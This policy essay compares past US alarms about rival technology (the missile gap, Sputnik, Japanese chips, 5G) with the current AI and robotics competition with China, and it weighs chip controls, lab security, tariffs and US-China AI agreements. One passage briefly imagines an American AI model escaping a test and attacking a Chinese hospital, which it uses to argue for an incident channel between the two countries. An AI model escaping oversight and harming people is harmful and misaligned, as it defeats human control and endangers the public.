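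General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, later explained in a passage quoted by the Nuclear Museum that without "positive knowledge to the contrary", he had to assume Germany's best scientists had the full support of their government and industry. This was sensible in 1942, since a needless bomb project would waste money but a German monopoly could lose the Allies the war. But an alarm based on this rule never ends unless someone looks for evidence against it. Groves did send people to look. The Alsos mission, which began in 1943, followed Allied troops into Europe, and in November 1944 its scientific head concluded that Germany had no bomb and wouldn't have one soon.

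The project continued anyway. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had joined it to deter Hitler, and his *Leaving the Bomb Project* explains why he went home before Christmas 1944. Almost nobody followed him. American officials had apparently ruled out Germany as the first target as early as May 1943, but scientists told Makhijani, a nuclear policy researcher, that they hadn't known. The war with Japan was a separate reason to carry on, so continuing wasn't necessarily wrong. But it is hard to give up a nearly finished weapon, and nobody had said in advance what would justify stopping.

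American experts then made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. According to Houghton's history of American atomic intelligence, their consensus was that 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviets tested one in August 1949. The Alsos mission could follow an army into Germany, but the Americans had no comparable way to inspect Soviet laboratories.

### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that a rocket that could launch a satellite could also drop a nuclear warhead on them. Senate Democratic leader Lyndon Johnson said that the winners of the space race would have "total control over the earth", which sounds much like a decisive strategic advantage.

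The Soviets were ahead in satellites largely because Eisenhower hadn't tried to beat them. According to *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter in a book on his presidency, an army rocket flew high enough to launch a satellite in September 1956, but officials had warned its designer, Wernher von Braun, not to put one on board. Eisenhower had assigned the satellite to a separate navy project so that scientists could share the results and the work wouldn't delay military missiles. After the army received its orders in November 1957, it put a satellite in orbit in 12 weeks.

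The wider belief that the Soviets were far ahead in missiles was wrong. They needed such a powerful rocket partly because they hadn't learned to make light instruments and warheads. Photographs from U-2 spy planes, which had flown over the Soviet Union since 1956, convinced Eisenhower that the Soviets were at most a few months ahead. He couldn't say so without exposing the flights, and his calm looked like complacency. His approval rating fell from 79% in January to 57% in November, though a school desegregation crisis and a weak economy also hurt him.

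Sputnik led to some excellent institutions. Congress created NASA within ten months, and NASA's own history shows a normal legislative process in which committees held hearings, the House and Senate passed different bills, and Eisenhower and Johnson met to settle who would sit on a policy board. Of NASA's first 8,240 staff, 8,000 came from an existing aeronautics agency. DARPA's *The Sputnik Surprise* dates the founding of the Pentagon's research agency, then called ARPA, to February 1958. ARPA later paid for the network that grew into the internet. Natural History's *Fellow Traveler* reports that funding for the National Science Foundation tripled and that a new education act gave students cheap loans and fellowships.

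Eisenhower's education secretary recalled that the administration's plan to support science and mathematics teaching predated Sputnik. After the launch, a Senate committee clerk suggested promoting an education bill as a defence measure to help it pass, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, and its sponsors renamed it the National Defense Education Act. This was a securitising move in support of an ordinary law. Congress also held hearings and created a space agency less than a year after the launch, which weakens the argument that urgent problems need exceptional powers.

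Eisenhower turned down much of what he was asked to do. The Gaither Committee, which he had appointed to study fallout shelters, told him in November 1957 to spend an extra $3–5 billion a year on defence and to plan for 600 intercontinental missiles instead of 80. It warned that American bombers might be almost defenceless by 1959. Eisenhower accepted about $2 billion, which was more than he thought necessary. He was also unenthusiastic about a rushed Moon shot, and remarked that the country had no enemies on the Moon.

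### The missile gap

In December 1957 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles ready by some time between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) calls this their greatest overestimate. By February 1960 the agencies had lowered the forecast and were counting launchers instead of missiles. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history, compare that forecast with the numbers that analysts later established:

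| Launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Joint forecast | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force forecast | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

The joint forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. Analysts could monitor Soviet missile tests, but they knew very little about how many missiles the Soviets were building. They assumed that Soviet leaders would mass-produce the missile they were testing. When the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted in February 1959 that mass production had begun, CIA papers presented his claim as fact. But the missile was enormous and couldn't hold its fuel for long, so Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better one.

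Some of the evidence available at the time correctly suggested that the Soviet missile force was not large. A panel of outside experts had expected 30 to 40 tests by the summer of 1959 but found only 25, which persuaded them that the Soviets were not running a crash programme. In 1960 a working group checked about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. CIA analysts calculated that a large force might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, and they saw no sign of them. The estimators correctly replied that the lack of evidence didn't prove there were no missiles, because U-2s had photographed only part of the country, but they should have given it more weight.

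The armed services also tended to favour estimates that suited them. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, gave the highest numbers, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. The Army and Navy were much closer to the truth, even though their estimates also served their own interests.

The CIA lost its best source of photographs because of the alarm. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 that was looking for missile bases, and the flights over their country ended. Satellites began to replace them that August. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for the CIA and the British, said the missile gap was a hoax and Khrushchev was trying to look stronger than he was. That summer, satellite photographs showed new bases still under construction. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet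 Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) then lowered the intelligence agencies' estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented, putting the number at about 50.

By this time the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas where missiles were most likely to be. If the Soviets had put 50 launchers in groups of eight, they would have had about six working bases. If each base had an even chance of being in a photograph, the chance of missing all six was less than 2% (0.5 to the sixth power). So even partial coverage was strong evidence against the Air Force's number. The agencies' forecasts also improved. They now expected 75 to 125 launchers in mid-1963, and there were 91.

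The new evidence also supported an older estimate that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe. The Soviets had built this large force while Americans argued about weapons that barely existed.

### Japan's computers and chips

In 1982 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason. The plan alarmed Americans because Japanese companies were already doing very well in cars and electronics. By June 1992 Japan had spent $400 million, missed many of its goals and offered to give the software away, according to a *New York Times* report reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The computer industry had moved in a different direction while the project kept to its plan. Outsiders could see signs of trouble earlier because the Japanese published their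 results. In 1989 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that a machine meant to have 1,000 processors had 64.

American companies responded to the Japanese project with a research consortium in Texas, and DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing Program. Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, describes how DARPA, which already wanted faster computers, used fear of Japan to help persuade politicians to support the programme. DARPA spent over $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, at least two and a half times the cost of the Japanese project. It promised a vehicle that could drive itself, an assistant for pilots and a system for managing battles, all of which depended on breakthroughs arriving on schedule. The programme never produced general-purpose AI, and a vision system built for driving, for example, couldn't be adapted to factory work. Research on speech recognition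 and language did much better, and companies and the armed forces used some of it.

The threat to American chipmakers was more serious. Japan overtook the United States as the largest producer of semiconductors in 1985. Two years later American companies founded SEMATECH, a consortium to improve chip manufacturing. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) traces the consortium's design partly to Japanese chip projects of the 1970s that were separate from the Fifth Generation, although SEMATECH is often grouped with the response to that program. The government was to pay $100 million a year for five years, and member companies paid at least as much and ran the research.

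GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), a review by Congress's auditors, found that SEMATECH had aimed for world leadership in five years but would reach only parity with Japan in manufacturing equipment. SEMATECH also paid too little attention at first to the companies that make chipmaking machines. In 1989 it learned that its members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers, and it moved much of its money to helping those suppliers.

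American chip companies recovered in the 1990s, but GAO's *Federal Research* says it is unclear how much credit SEMATECH deserves. One of the few careful studies found that membership slightly reduced companies' own research spending, perhaps because they stopped duplicating each other's work. Flamm and Wang dispute parts of that study. The best evidence in SEMATECH's favour is that its members kept paying, and paid more than before, after federal funding ended in 1996.

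### Solar panels, 5G and drones

People who think Americans are too relaxed about China often cite three industries in which Chinese companies took the lead. In each, American officials acted late or focused on something else.

**Solar panels.** Bell Labs made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and American companies were still major producers in the 1990s. Washington funded research and later gave tax credits to people who installed panels, wherever the panels were made. Germany created the most important market by guaranteeing high prices for solar power from 2000. Chinese companies, with cheap credit and help from local governments, built huge factories to supply that market. By the time the United States imposed tariffs in 2012, China made more than half of the world's panels.

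An earlier programme of guaranteed purchases might have kept more factories in America. It would have had to last ten years or more, so it would have been more like long-term industrial policy than an emergency response. American buyers would also have paid more for panels.

**5G equipment.** When mobile operators began to introduce 5G networks in 2019, the large American makers of network equipment had already disappeared. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and Motorola sold its network business to Nokia Siemens in 2011. The US government mostly left the industry to the market, while Huawei won customers abroad with low prices and loans from Chinese state banks. The Trump administration restricted American sales to Huawei in 2019 and pressed allies to keep it out of their networks, but no emergency programme could have quickly rebuilt the American industry.

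A rescue in 2006 might have kept Lucent American. But at the time, Lucent looked like another company that had overexpanded in the dot-com boom, and 5G was more than a decade away. The damage was also smaller than the phrase "losing 5G" suggests, because American operators could buy from Ericsson in Sweden and Nokia in Finland.

**Small drones.** Robbins told Congress that China used subsidised, below-cost products to "decimate" the American commercial drone industry and is now doing the same in robotics. His trade association's members would gain from federal help. Subsidies also explain only part of the American industry's decline. American companies led in large military drones but never had a secure lead in cheap ones. By 2013 DJI, based among Shenzhen's parts suppliers, was selling drones that beginners could fly. American businesses usually needed individual permission to use drones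 until aviation officials issued general rules in 2016.

Earlier rules and government purchases would have helped American manufacturers, and neither required emergency powers. Matching Shenzhen's costs would have been much harder. Robbins's argument is stronger on Ukraine, where commercial drones quickly became important weapons. A product that looks like a toy can matter a great deal to an army ten years later, but officials in 2013 would have needed unusual foresight to see that.

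### How the cases compare

| Case | Was the gap real? | Did people measure it well? | Did the response address it? | What outlasted the alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb | No, America was ahead | Only from 1944 | It would have, had the threat been real | Nuclear weapons and the laboratories that design them |
| Sputnik | Yes in satellites, hardly in missiles | Fairly well in secret, badly in public | Yes | NASA, DARPA and science funding |
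| Missile gap | No | Very badly until 1961 | More weapons didn't, better intelligence did | Spy satellites |
| Fifth Generation | No, it was mostly a plan | Badly, by its promises | DARPA missed its main goals too | Speech and language research |
| Japanese chips | Yes | Well for chipmakers, late for their suppliers | Partly | A consortium that companies paid for themselves |
| Solar panels | Yes | Yes, from sales | Too late | Tariffs |
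| 5G equipment | Yes, but allies could supply it | Yes, but late | It restricted Huawei without creating an American rival | Limits on Huawei |
| Small drones | Yes | Well for sales, badly for military value | Too late to keep the market | Reliance on Chinese suppliers |

### Signs of a false alarm

One warning sign is comparing what a rival might do with what America already plans to do. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* describes the gap as a comparison between the American missiles then on order and a mistaken forecast of Soviet ones. Another is relying heavily on what the rival says about itself. Khrushchev wanted to frighten Americans, and the Japanese planners had an ambitious project to promote.

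It is also a bad sign when the expected evidence fails to appear and people change only the predicted date. After 1957 the CIA's estimators meant to make "relatively gradual adjustments", so their estimates were still far too high three years later. They would have done better to ask at the start what a crash programme would need and how soon those things should be visible. The same questions were worth asking about Sam Altman's 2017 claim that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project".

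An alarm can show these signs and still be justified. In 1942 there was very little physical evidence for the forecast of a German bomb, but preparing for one was still right because the possible harm was so great. The signs do justify spending money on finding out whether the threat is real, and agreeing beforehand on what would end the programme.

### Signs of a missed alarm

The evidence of a missed alarm is often mundane. Companies lose sales for several years, their suppliers close, and the remaining factories buy their machines abroad. These changes can seem unimportant because American researchers may still be the best in the world. SEMATECH's members knew they were losing to Japan, but they learned that their suppliers were also in danger only after a survey of their own purchasing.

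Agreement among experts can be falsely reassuring if they have little evidence. The experts who agreed that the Soviet Union would have a bomb in 1953 had almost no information about its programme. Low prices can also hide a problem, because the customers who benefit from them have no reason to complain.

By these signs, AI and robotics look like different cases. The claim that China could soon win a race to superintelligence depends mostly on forecasts, although China's lag of about half a year in AI models is measured from existing products. In robotics, Chinese factories install nine times as many industrial robots as American factories do, which is closer to the dull kind of evidence that came before the losses in solar panels and drones.

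### Where the comparison breaks down

Eisenhower could decide which rocket would carry a satellite because the government controlled the programmes. Private companies now pay for most American AI development, and the largest are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year. NASA started with a budget of about $340 million. A new agency with the same budget, adjusted for inflation, would add very little to what the companies already spend on AI.

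SEMATECH is a closer precedent, because companies led it and paid at least half of its costs. But it worked on manufacturing problems that all its members shared, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic compete to build what a national AGI programme would develop. SEMATECH's approach might suit robot makers better, since many of them need the same motors, magnets and safety tests.

AI software is also much easier to copy than a missile. Soviet spies obtained American bomb designs, but Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and factories, and their first test came four years after Hiroshima. Someone who steals an AI model can use it as soon as they have enough chips. The commission that proposed a Manhattan-style programme for AGI in 2024 therefore chose an awkward precedent, because the Manhattan Project failed to keep its secrets from the Soviet Union. Easy copying also makes falling behind less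 dangerous. An American company can download a Chinese open-weight model in a day, but it would have to build a factory to make solar panels or robot joints.

Warning times have changed as well. In 1961, analysts worked out that even the simpler Soviet missile bases took about two years to build, so satellites could find them long before they were ready. Large data centres are also slow to build and easy to see from space, but a better way of training AI might need no new building, and a rival could use it for months before anyone outside knew.

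The Soviet Union didn't depend on American parts for its missiles. Chinese AI companies get much of their computing power from American-designed chips, while American robot makers need Chinese magnets, so each country can now hurt the other by cutting off supplies. SEMATECH's experience suggests that making everything at home is a poor answer. It tried to build a supply chain entirely from American companies. CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act* reports that SEMATECH put $75 million into GCA, which made machines for printing patterns on chips, but GCA still closed. American chipmakers could at least buy similar machines from Japan, an ally, whereas a robot maker that lost its Chinese magnets today would have far fewer alternative suppliers.

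## Choosing measures that fit the danger

The US government can judge each proposed response to Chinese AI and robots by whether it would prevent enough harm to outweigh its drawbacks, without first deciding whether to call the competition a national crisis. Better security at AI laboratories passes this test even if the danger is fairly small. A government project to build AGI could make the danger worse, so it probably fails even if the danger is large.

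### A test for each measure

A measure is worth taking if its expected benefit is greater than its cost. The expected benefit is the chance that the harm is real, times the size of the harm, times the share of it that the measure would prevent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that falling behind China would do $100 billion of harm, and a proposed measure would prevent a quarter of it. The expected benefit is 0.2 × $100 billion × 0.25 = $5 billion, so the measure is worth taking if it costs less than $5 billion.

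Nobody knows the real numbers, but people who estimate them differently can still agree on whether to adopt a measure. In this example, a measure that costs 3 is worth adopting if the chance of harm is above 12%, and one that costs 8 is worth adopting only if the chance is above 32%. Someone who puts the chance at 15% and someone who puts it at 30% should both accept the first measure and reject the second.

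The cost of a measure should include any added risk from weakened safeguards. Suppose the measure that costs 3 also skips some safety tests, which adds one percentage point to the chance of an AI accident with a harm of 300. That adds 0.01 × 300 = 3 to the cost, for a total of 6. The measure then fails because its benefit is only 5. Keeping the tests might slow the programme so that it prevented only 22% of the harm instead of 25%. That would lower the benefit by 0.6 to 4.4, but the cost would stay at 3, so the measure would pass.

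A crisis measure can be worth its cost and still be a worse choice than an ordinary one. If the total harm is 20 units, a crisis programme that prevents 25% of it at a cost of 3 has a net benefit of 2, while an ordinary programme that prevents 20% at a cost of 1 has a net benefit of 3. The crisis programme would then fail Floyd's condition that exceptional measures must do better than less harmful alternatives.

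A measure can also raise the chance of the harm it is meant to prevent. If a harm of 100 units has a 20% chance of happening, the expected harm is 20 units. If an American programme frightened Beijing into a race and raised that chance to 30%, the expected harm would be 22.5 units, even if the programme prevented a quarter of the harm.

### A government-led AGI project

Leopold Aschenbrenner and the Review Commission proposed government-led AGI projects in 2024, and Congress hasn't created one. The harm they feared, China dominating the world with superintelligence, would be so great that even a small chance of it matters. The case for a project is weakest on how much it would reduce that risk. Federal money would add little to what American companies already spend. The government could use its legal powers to give the project priority for chips, but that would take them from companies already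 ahead of China.

A better argument for a single project is that it could end the race between American companies. Teams on the same project would have less reason to cut corners to beat each other, and one organisation might be easier for the government to guard than several. But a single project would also put the most powerful AI under one president's control, and Chinese leaders would probably take it as proof that the United States was racing China. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang opposed an AGI Manhattan Project in 2025 partly because they expected China to notice it and respond.

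Planning for such a project would cost much less than starting it. Officials could draft contracts and choose sites now, then start the project only if Beijing began to pool its companies' chips.

### Chip export controls

Chip controls can lengthen the American lead without making American companies hurry. Anthropic and David Feith want tighter controls. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* summarises the opposing argument that controls shut American firms out of a huge market and push China to become self-sufficient.

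Until recently, Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could rent time on them from data centres in Southeast Asia. The data centres had bought the chips legally, as the consultant Paul Triolo explains in Pak (2026), *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule to stop this. Suppliers and data centres now need a licence if a site will give Chinese companies computing power above a set limit. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, which is less than 1% of the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger.

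Data centres that already rent out more than this have 90 days to get a licence, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned and the supplier reports the shipments every month.

#### What the rule could achieve

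Estimates by the Institute for Progress suggest that cutting off China's access to rented chips would lengthen the American lead modestly. By the institute's conversion, each doubling of the American compute advantage adds 3.25 months to the lead. Taking away every rented chip would cut China's compute by 22% and add a little over a month. If Chinese companies do half of their frontier training on rented chips, losing those chips would add 3.25 months.

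Licensed sales could easily cancel this gain. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Nvidia's H200 is still the best chip China can buy with a licence. An H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100. Three million H200s, the number the Council on Foreign Relations considered, would increase China's compute by 65% and shorten the lead by more than two months. So far Beijing has done the most to prevent this, by holding up the sales, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that there had been few orders.

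#### What it costs

The economist Haishi Li told Pak that the controls will slow Chinese AI developers but give Chinese chipmakers "the whole Chinese market". Triolo said Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips, though Chinese chipmakers could start to catch up with demand next year. The help that the controls give Chinese chipmakers matters more the longer the contest lasts.

China might also retaliate. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A limit on exports of rare-earth magnets would hurt American robot makers, so a chip rule could end up harming a different industry as well.

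The rule's legal basis is uncertain too. The Commerce Department used to tell companies that selling computing capacity wasn't an export, and it had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) criticises the department for now saying that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. Companies that relied on the department's earlier advice have reason to distrust its current guidance.

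Officials could have avoided some of this by acting earlier. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that the House passed the remote access bill in January, but the Senate never did. Jensen Huang then resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. The new rule came out the following week, and Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, thinks the controversy drove it. Congress had known about the gap for at least a year, and a law passed in the normal way would have given the rule a firmer basis.

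Controls on chipmaking machines probably pass the test more easily than controls on rented chips. China would need many years to copy the best machines, while a company that loses access to one data centre can look for another. But the machines come mostly from the Netherlands and Japan. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* describes Senate proposals to compel those allies to match American restrictions. Persuading them would take longer, but an ally that agrees with the policy is more likely to enforce it.

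### Power, security, regulation and exports

American companies need more electricity, so building power plants and data centres faster would be very useful even if the danger from China is small. Congress could pay for more staff to review permits and set deadlines for decisions without emergency powers. Skipping environmental review might save more time on one project, but it could strengthen local opposition to the next.

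Federal policies also conflict. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) blocked new foreign-made models of connected power inverters, which convert current from solar panels and batteries for use on the grid. Officials reasonably feared that foreign firms could switch them off remotely, but The Straits Times notes that American data-centre construction will depend on a reliable supply of inverters.

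Security against theft passes the test on almost any view of China. It protects the lead, keeps dangerous models away from criminals, and doesn't require anyone to build AI faster. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation has shortened the American lead by more than five times as much as ending remote access would lengthen it. Companies could check customers' identities more carefully and warn each other about suspicious accounts, though determined copiers would still get some answers. The government could help laboratories find spies and test their defences. The main harm to avoid is driving away the Chinese-born researchers who help keep America ahead.

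The case for lighter regulation is much weaker when supporters present it as a single measure, because rules differ so much in their effects. Removing two contradictory state requirements saves companies money and does the public little harm, but removing a safety test saves a few weeks at most, and the added danger could far outweigh that. Officials who want to deregulate to compete should be able to say how many months of delay each rule causes.

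Exporting American technology, the policy David Sacks favours, makes most sense for data centres, which buyers may keep for years. It conflicts with the controls, since a Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia more easily than one in Texas. The November rule is meant to resolve this by favouring American-owned data centres abroad, where Washington can more easily find out who the customers are. But a Brazilian or Singaporean company now faces a licensing process that its American competitor can avoid. Some of these companies may decide Huawei is a more dependable supplier.

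### Keeping foreign robots out

American robot policy has concentrated on imports. Understanding Robots reports that Jenn Wall, general counsel of Google's robotics software company Intrinsic, called such measures "defensive" at a conference in October and said the country needed the right mix of defensive and "offensive" measures.

The strictest measure comes from the FCC, which must approve most electronic devices before anyone can sell them in the United States. On 28 July 2026, after a group of national security officials decided that foreign-made mobile robots posed an unacceptable risk, the commission stopped approving new models. The restriction covers humanoids, four-legged robots and other machines that move themselves around. According to the FCC (2026), it doesn't affect models the commission had already approved, robots that people already own, or purchases by the federal government.

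The restriction does a poor job of addressing the officials' first concern, spying and remote control. A Chinese robot dog approved in June can stay on sale even if it has the same camera and insecure software as a newer model that the FCC blocks. The exemption for federal buyers is also strange, because a spy would probably rather have a robot in a government building than in a warehouse, although other purchasing rules may apply to those buyers. A security standard for all robots, checked by independent tests, would also cover older models and American ones.

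Their second concern was dependence on foreign suppliers. The restriction fits this concern better, because it gives American makers of mobile robots a protected home market while they improve their products. But it doesn't cover fixed industrial arms, where China's lead is best documented, or replace Chinese magnets and motors. American customers will also have fewer robots to choose from, which could slow robot makers in gaining the experience they say they need most.

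The Department of War can exempt a robot. Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026) says the department has approved applications in batches since September, and considers whether the company is committed to manufacturing in the United States. This could attract some factories, but it also requires an official who is supposed to judge whether a robot is dangerous to consider the separate question of where the company plans to invest.

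The FCC has already had to make an exception for Intel, which is central to American chip policy. The Vanguard USA reports that the company got a one-year waiver to keep using and servicing certain automated vehicles in its American chip factories.

### Tariffs and the October proclamation

Trump's Section 232 proclamation of 28 October 2026 is much broader than the FCC's restriction and includes industrial robots, machine tools and their parts. According to the Commerce Department, as reported in Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Proclamation On Imports Of Robotics, Industrial Machinery* (2026), nearly all modern American defence systems depend on such equipment.

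Officials must report to Trump on the trade talks by about 26 April 2027. He could then impose tariffs or quotas, or set up a programme to encourage investment in American production. According to The Vanguard USA, this was the third such investigation in three months to end in talks, after those on aircraft and wind turbines. The law gives the talks some force because the president is supposed to take whatever other action he thinks necessary if they fail within 180 days.

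Waiting was sensible because a tariff on robots taxes the factories that the government wants to automate. The administration has partly accepted this in its tariffs on metal products. The White House's *Further Adjusting the Tariff Regimes for Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper* records that in April Trump temporarily set the duty on fixed industrial machinery at 15%, compared with 25% for other products made mostly of these metals.

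Tariffs and tax credits have opposite effects on how quickly a robot pays for itself. Suppose a robot costs $150,000 to buy and install, including $60,000 for imported equipment, and saves a factory $37,500 a year, so that it pays for itself in four years. A 25% tariff on the imported equipment would lengthen this to 4.4 years, while a 25% tax credit on the whole cost would shorten it to three. The tariff could still be worth its cost if it led someone to build a robot factory in the United States, but that factory might take years to open, and robot buyers would pay more in the meantime.

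### Helping American factories use robots

Wang and Marsh recommend a 25% tax credit for companies that adopt robots and other automation. They also want community college training for technicians, and a robotics programme in the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a federal service that advises small and medium-sized manufacturers. Companies can already deduct the full cost of new equipment in the first year, under a tax rule that Congress recently made permanent.

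Support for adoption addresses the American problem more directly, since so few manufacturing firms use robots. But a general tax credit could be expensive. If each of the 38,500 industrial robots installed in 2025 had cost $150,000, a 25% credit would have cost about $1.4 billion even if it had led to no additional installations. If it had increased installations by a fifth, to 46,200, it would have cost about $1.7 billion, or $225,000 for each additional robot, more than the robot's price.

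Most of that money would have gone to companies that were going to buy robots anyway. American manufacturers would have kept it, so it would not all have been wasted, but a credit limited to a firm's first few robots would do more for each dollar. Training and advice may do even more where firms lack people who can install and repair the machines. At the October conference, Mike Cicco, who runs FANUC's American arm, said a two-year community college degree could lead to a job programming robots for $75,000 a year.

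### A robotics commission and a national strategy

The National Commission on Robotics Act would create a commission to study these choices. Two senators from each party introduced it, and the House has a companion bill. Congressional leaders would appoint 12 of the 18 members, and the president would appoint the other six. The commission would have to publish an interim report within a year and a final one within two. Congress had not passed the bill when Wang and Marsh urged it to do so.

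Supporters of a commission include Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, FANUC's American arm and the industry's trade association, all of which could gain from spending it might recommend. But they have a fair complaint that dozens of federal agencies deal with robotics and no office is responsible for the whole subject. One result is that the FCC keeps out foreign robots while other agencies try to get more robots into factories.

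A commission would cost very little, so it passes the test if it improves even one large decision. The objection is that it would be slow. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027, the final report might not appear until 2029, and SCSP's private commission has already published its preliminary findings. Congress could make the official commission more useful by asking it to settle questions that SCSP's work leaves open, such as which parts American robot makers couldn't replace in a war and how many American robots do profitable work. Congress could pay for technician training without waiting for the answers.

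*Understanding Robots* reports that speakers at the October conference repeatedly asked for a national strategy. Such a strategy could be anything from a list of goals to a budget. South Korea's plan is worth $2.2 billion, while the main American public-private institute for robotics in manufacturing runs on about $30 million, according to Wang and Marsh. A useful American strategy would put one office in charge and choose a few weaknesses to fix. It would also have to say what the government won't pay for, or it will end up including every robot company.

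#### The cost to allies

The United States needs its allies more in robotics than in AI models, because Japan and Germany make the precise machines and parts that American factories lack. But the FCC's restriction applies to robots from every foreign country, and a congressional aide told the October conference that it treats "Canada and China similarly". Mintz adds that it depends on where a company makes the robot rather than who owns the company. The restriction therefore also applies to robots that an American firm builds in Canada.

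Some members of Congress want to exempt NATO allies. That would help Canada and Germany but leave out Japan and South Korea, which matter more to the robot industry than most NATO members. Basing exemptions on a list of trusted suppliers would work better. The October negotiations are a chance to draw one up, with shared security tests and promises to keep supplying parts in a crisis. Allied companies would still compete with American ones, which some members of the robotics lobby may dislike, but America would have more places to buy from if China cut off supplies.

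### What Trump and Xi have agreed

American and Chinese leaders have begun to discuss restraint, but they have put little of it in writing.

| Meeting | Agreement on AI | How it became public | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | People keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | A White House statement | How either country would check |
| Trump and Xi, September 2026 | A dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for AI incidents | Announcements by both governments | Who runs the channel and what follows an alert |
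| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | People stay involved in military decisions | Bessent's television interview | What counts as a major action, and how either country would check |

At the September summit in Washington, Xi urged AI safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The incident channel could still be valuable. If an American model escaped a test and attacked a Chinese hospital, a quick warning might keep Beijing from treating the attack as an act of war. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel. Without clear instructions, an official who has to warn a rival about an embarrassing failure may well wait too long.

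Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the remote-access rule took effect. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". These are different standards, since an automatic gun that shoots down a drone in half a second might break the first but satisfy the second.

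Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi called for AI to remain "under human control", a much broader phrase. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump told reporters he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", but also said that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's abbreviation for superintelligence.

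Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that the United States must stay ahead. He is right that rivals can agree on limits. Xi also met Trump three days after the Commerce Department released a rule that China's government strongly opposed, which is some evidence that chip controls don't make talks impossible. The meeting is weak evidence that Xi would make major concessions.

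The United States could make its promise firmer without waiting for China. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgement in military AI, but Congress hasn't passed them. The two militaries can also use their existing contacts. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that their working group on crisis communication met in Washington in early November. An AI incident at sea or in the air would probably reach those officers before it reached a new dialogue run by finance ministers.

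### Checking whether the other side complies

A promise to keep people in charge of weapons is very hard to verify. From outside, a missile launch that an officer approved looks the same as one that a computer started on its own, and an army could remove the need for human approval with a software update. Limits on training powerful models are easier to check because the training uses large data centres, which satellites can find and inspectors can visit.

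Suppose each country declared 20 large data centres, and inspectors visited five at random every three months. If one site broke the rules all year, inspectors would have a 68% chance of visiting it at least once (1 − 0.75⁴). They would then need to recognise the violation, perhaps from sealed records of chip use. Secret sites are a bigger problem, although a very large one needs power and cooling that are difficult to hide.

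Detecting cheating quickly matters as much as detecting it at all. China is roughly half a year behind, so a United States that had paused could still be ahead if it discovered cheating after three months, but might not be if discovery took a year. A longer American lead would therefore allow slower, less intrusive inspections, which is a better use of the lead than many its supporters suggest.

### Deterring a dash for superintelligence

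Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would restrain both countries through "mutually assured AI malfunction", the threat that rivals would sabotage any project getting close to superintelligence. They also want governments to agree on what would trigger an attack, and to build large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

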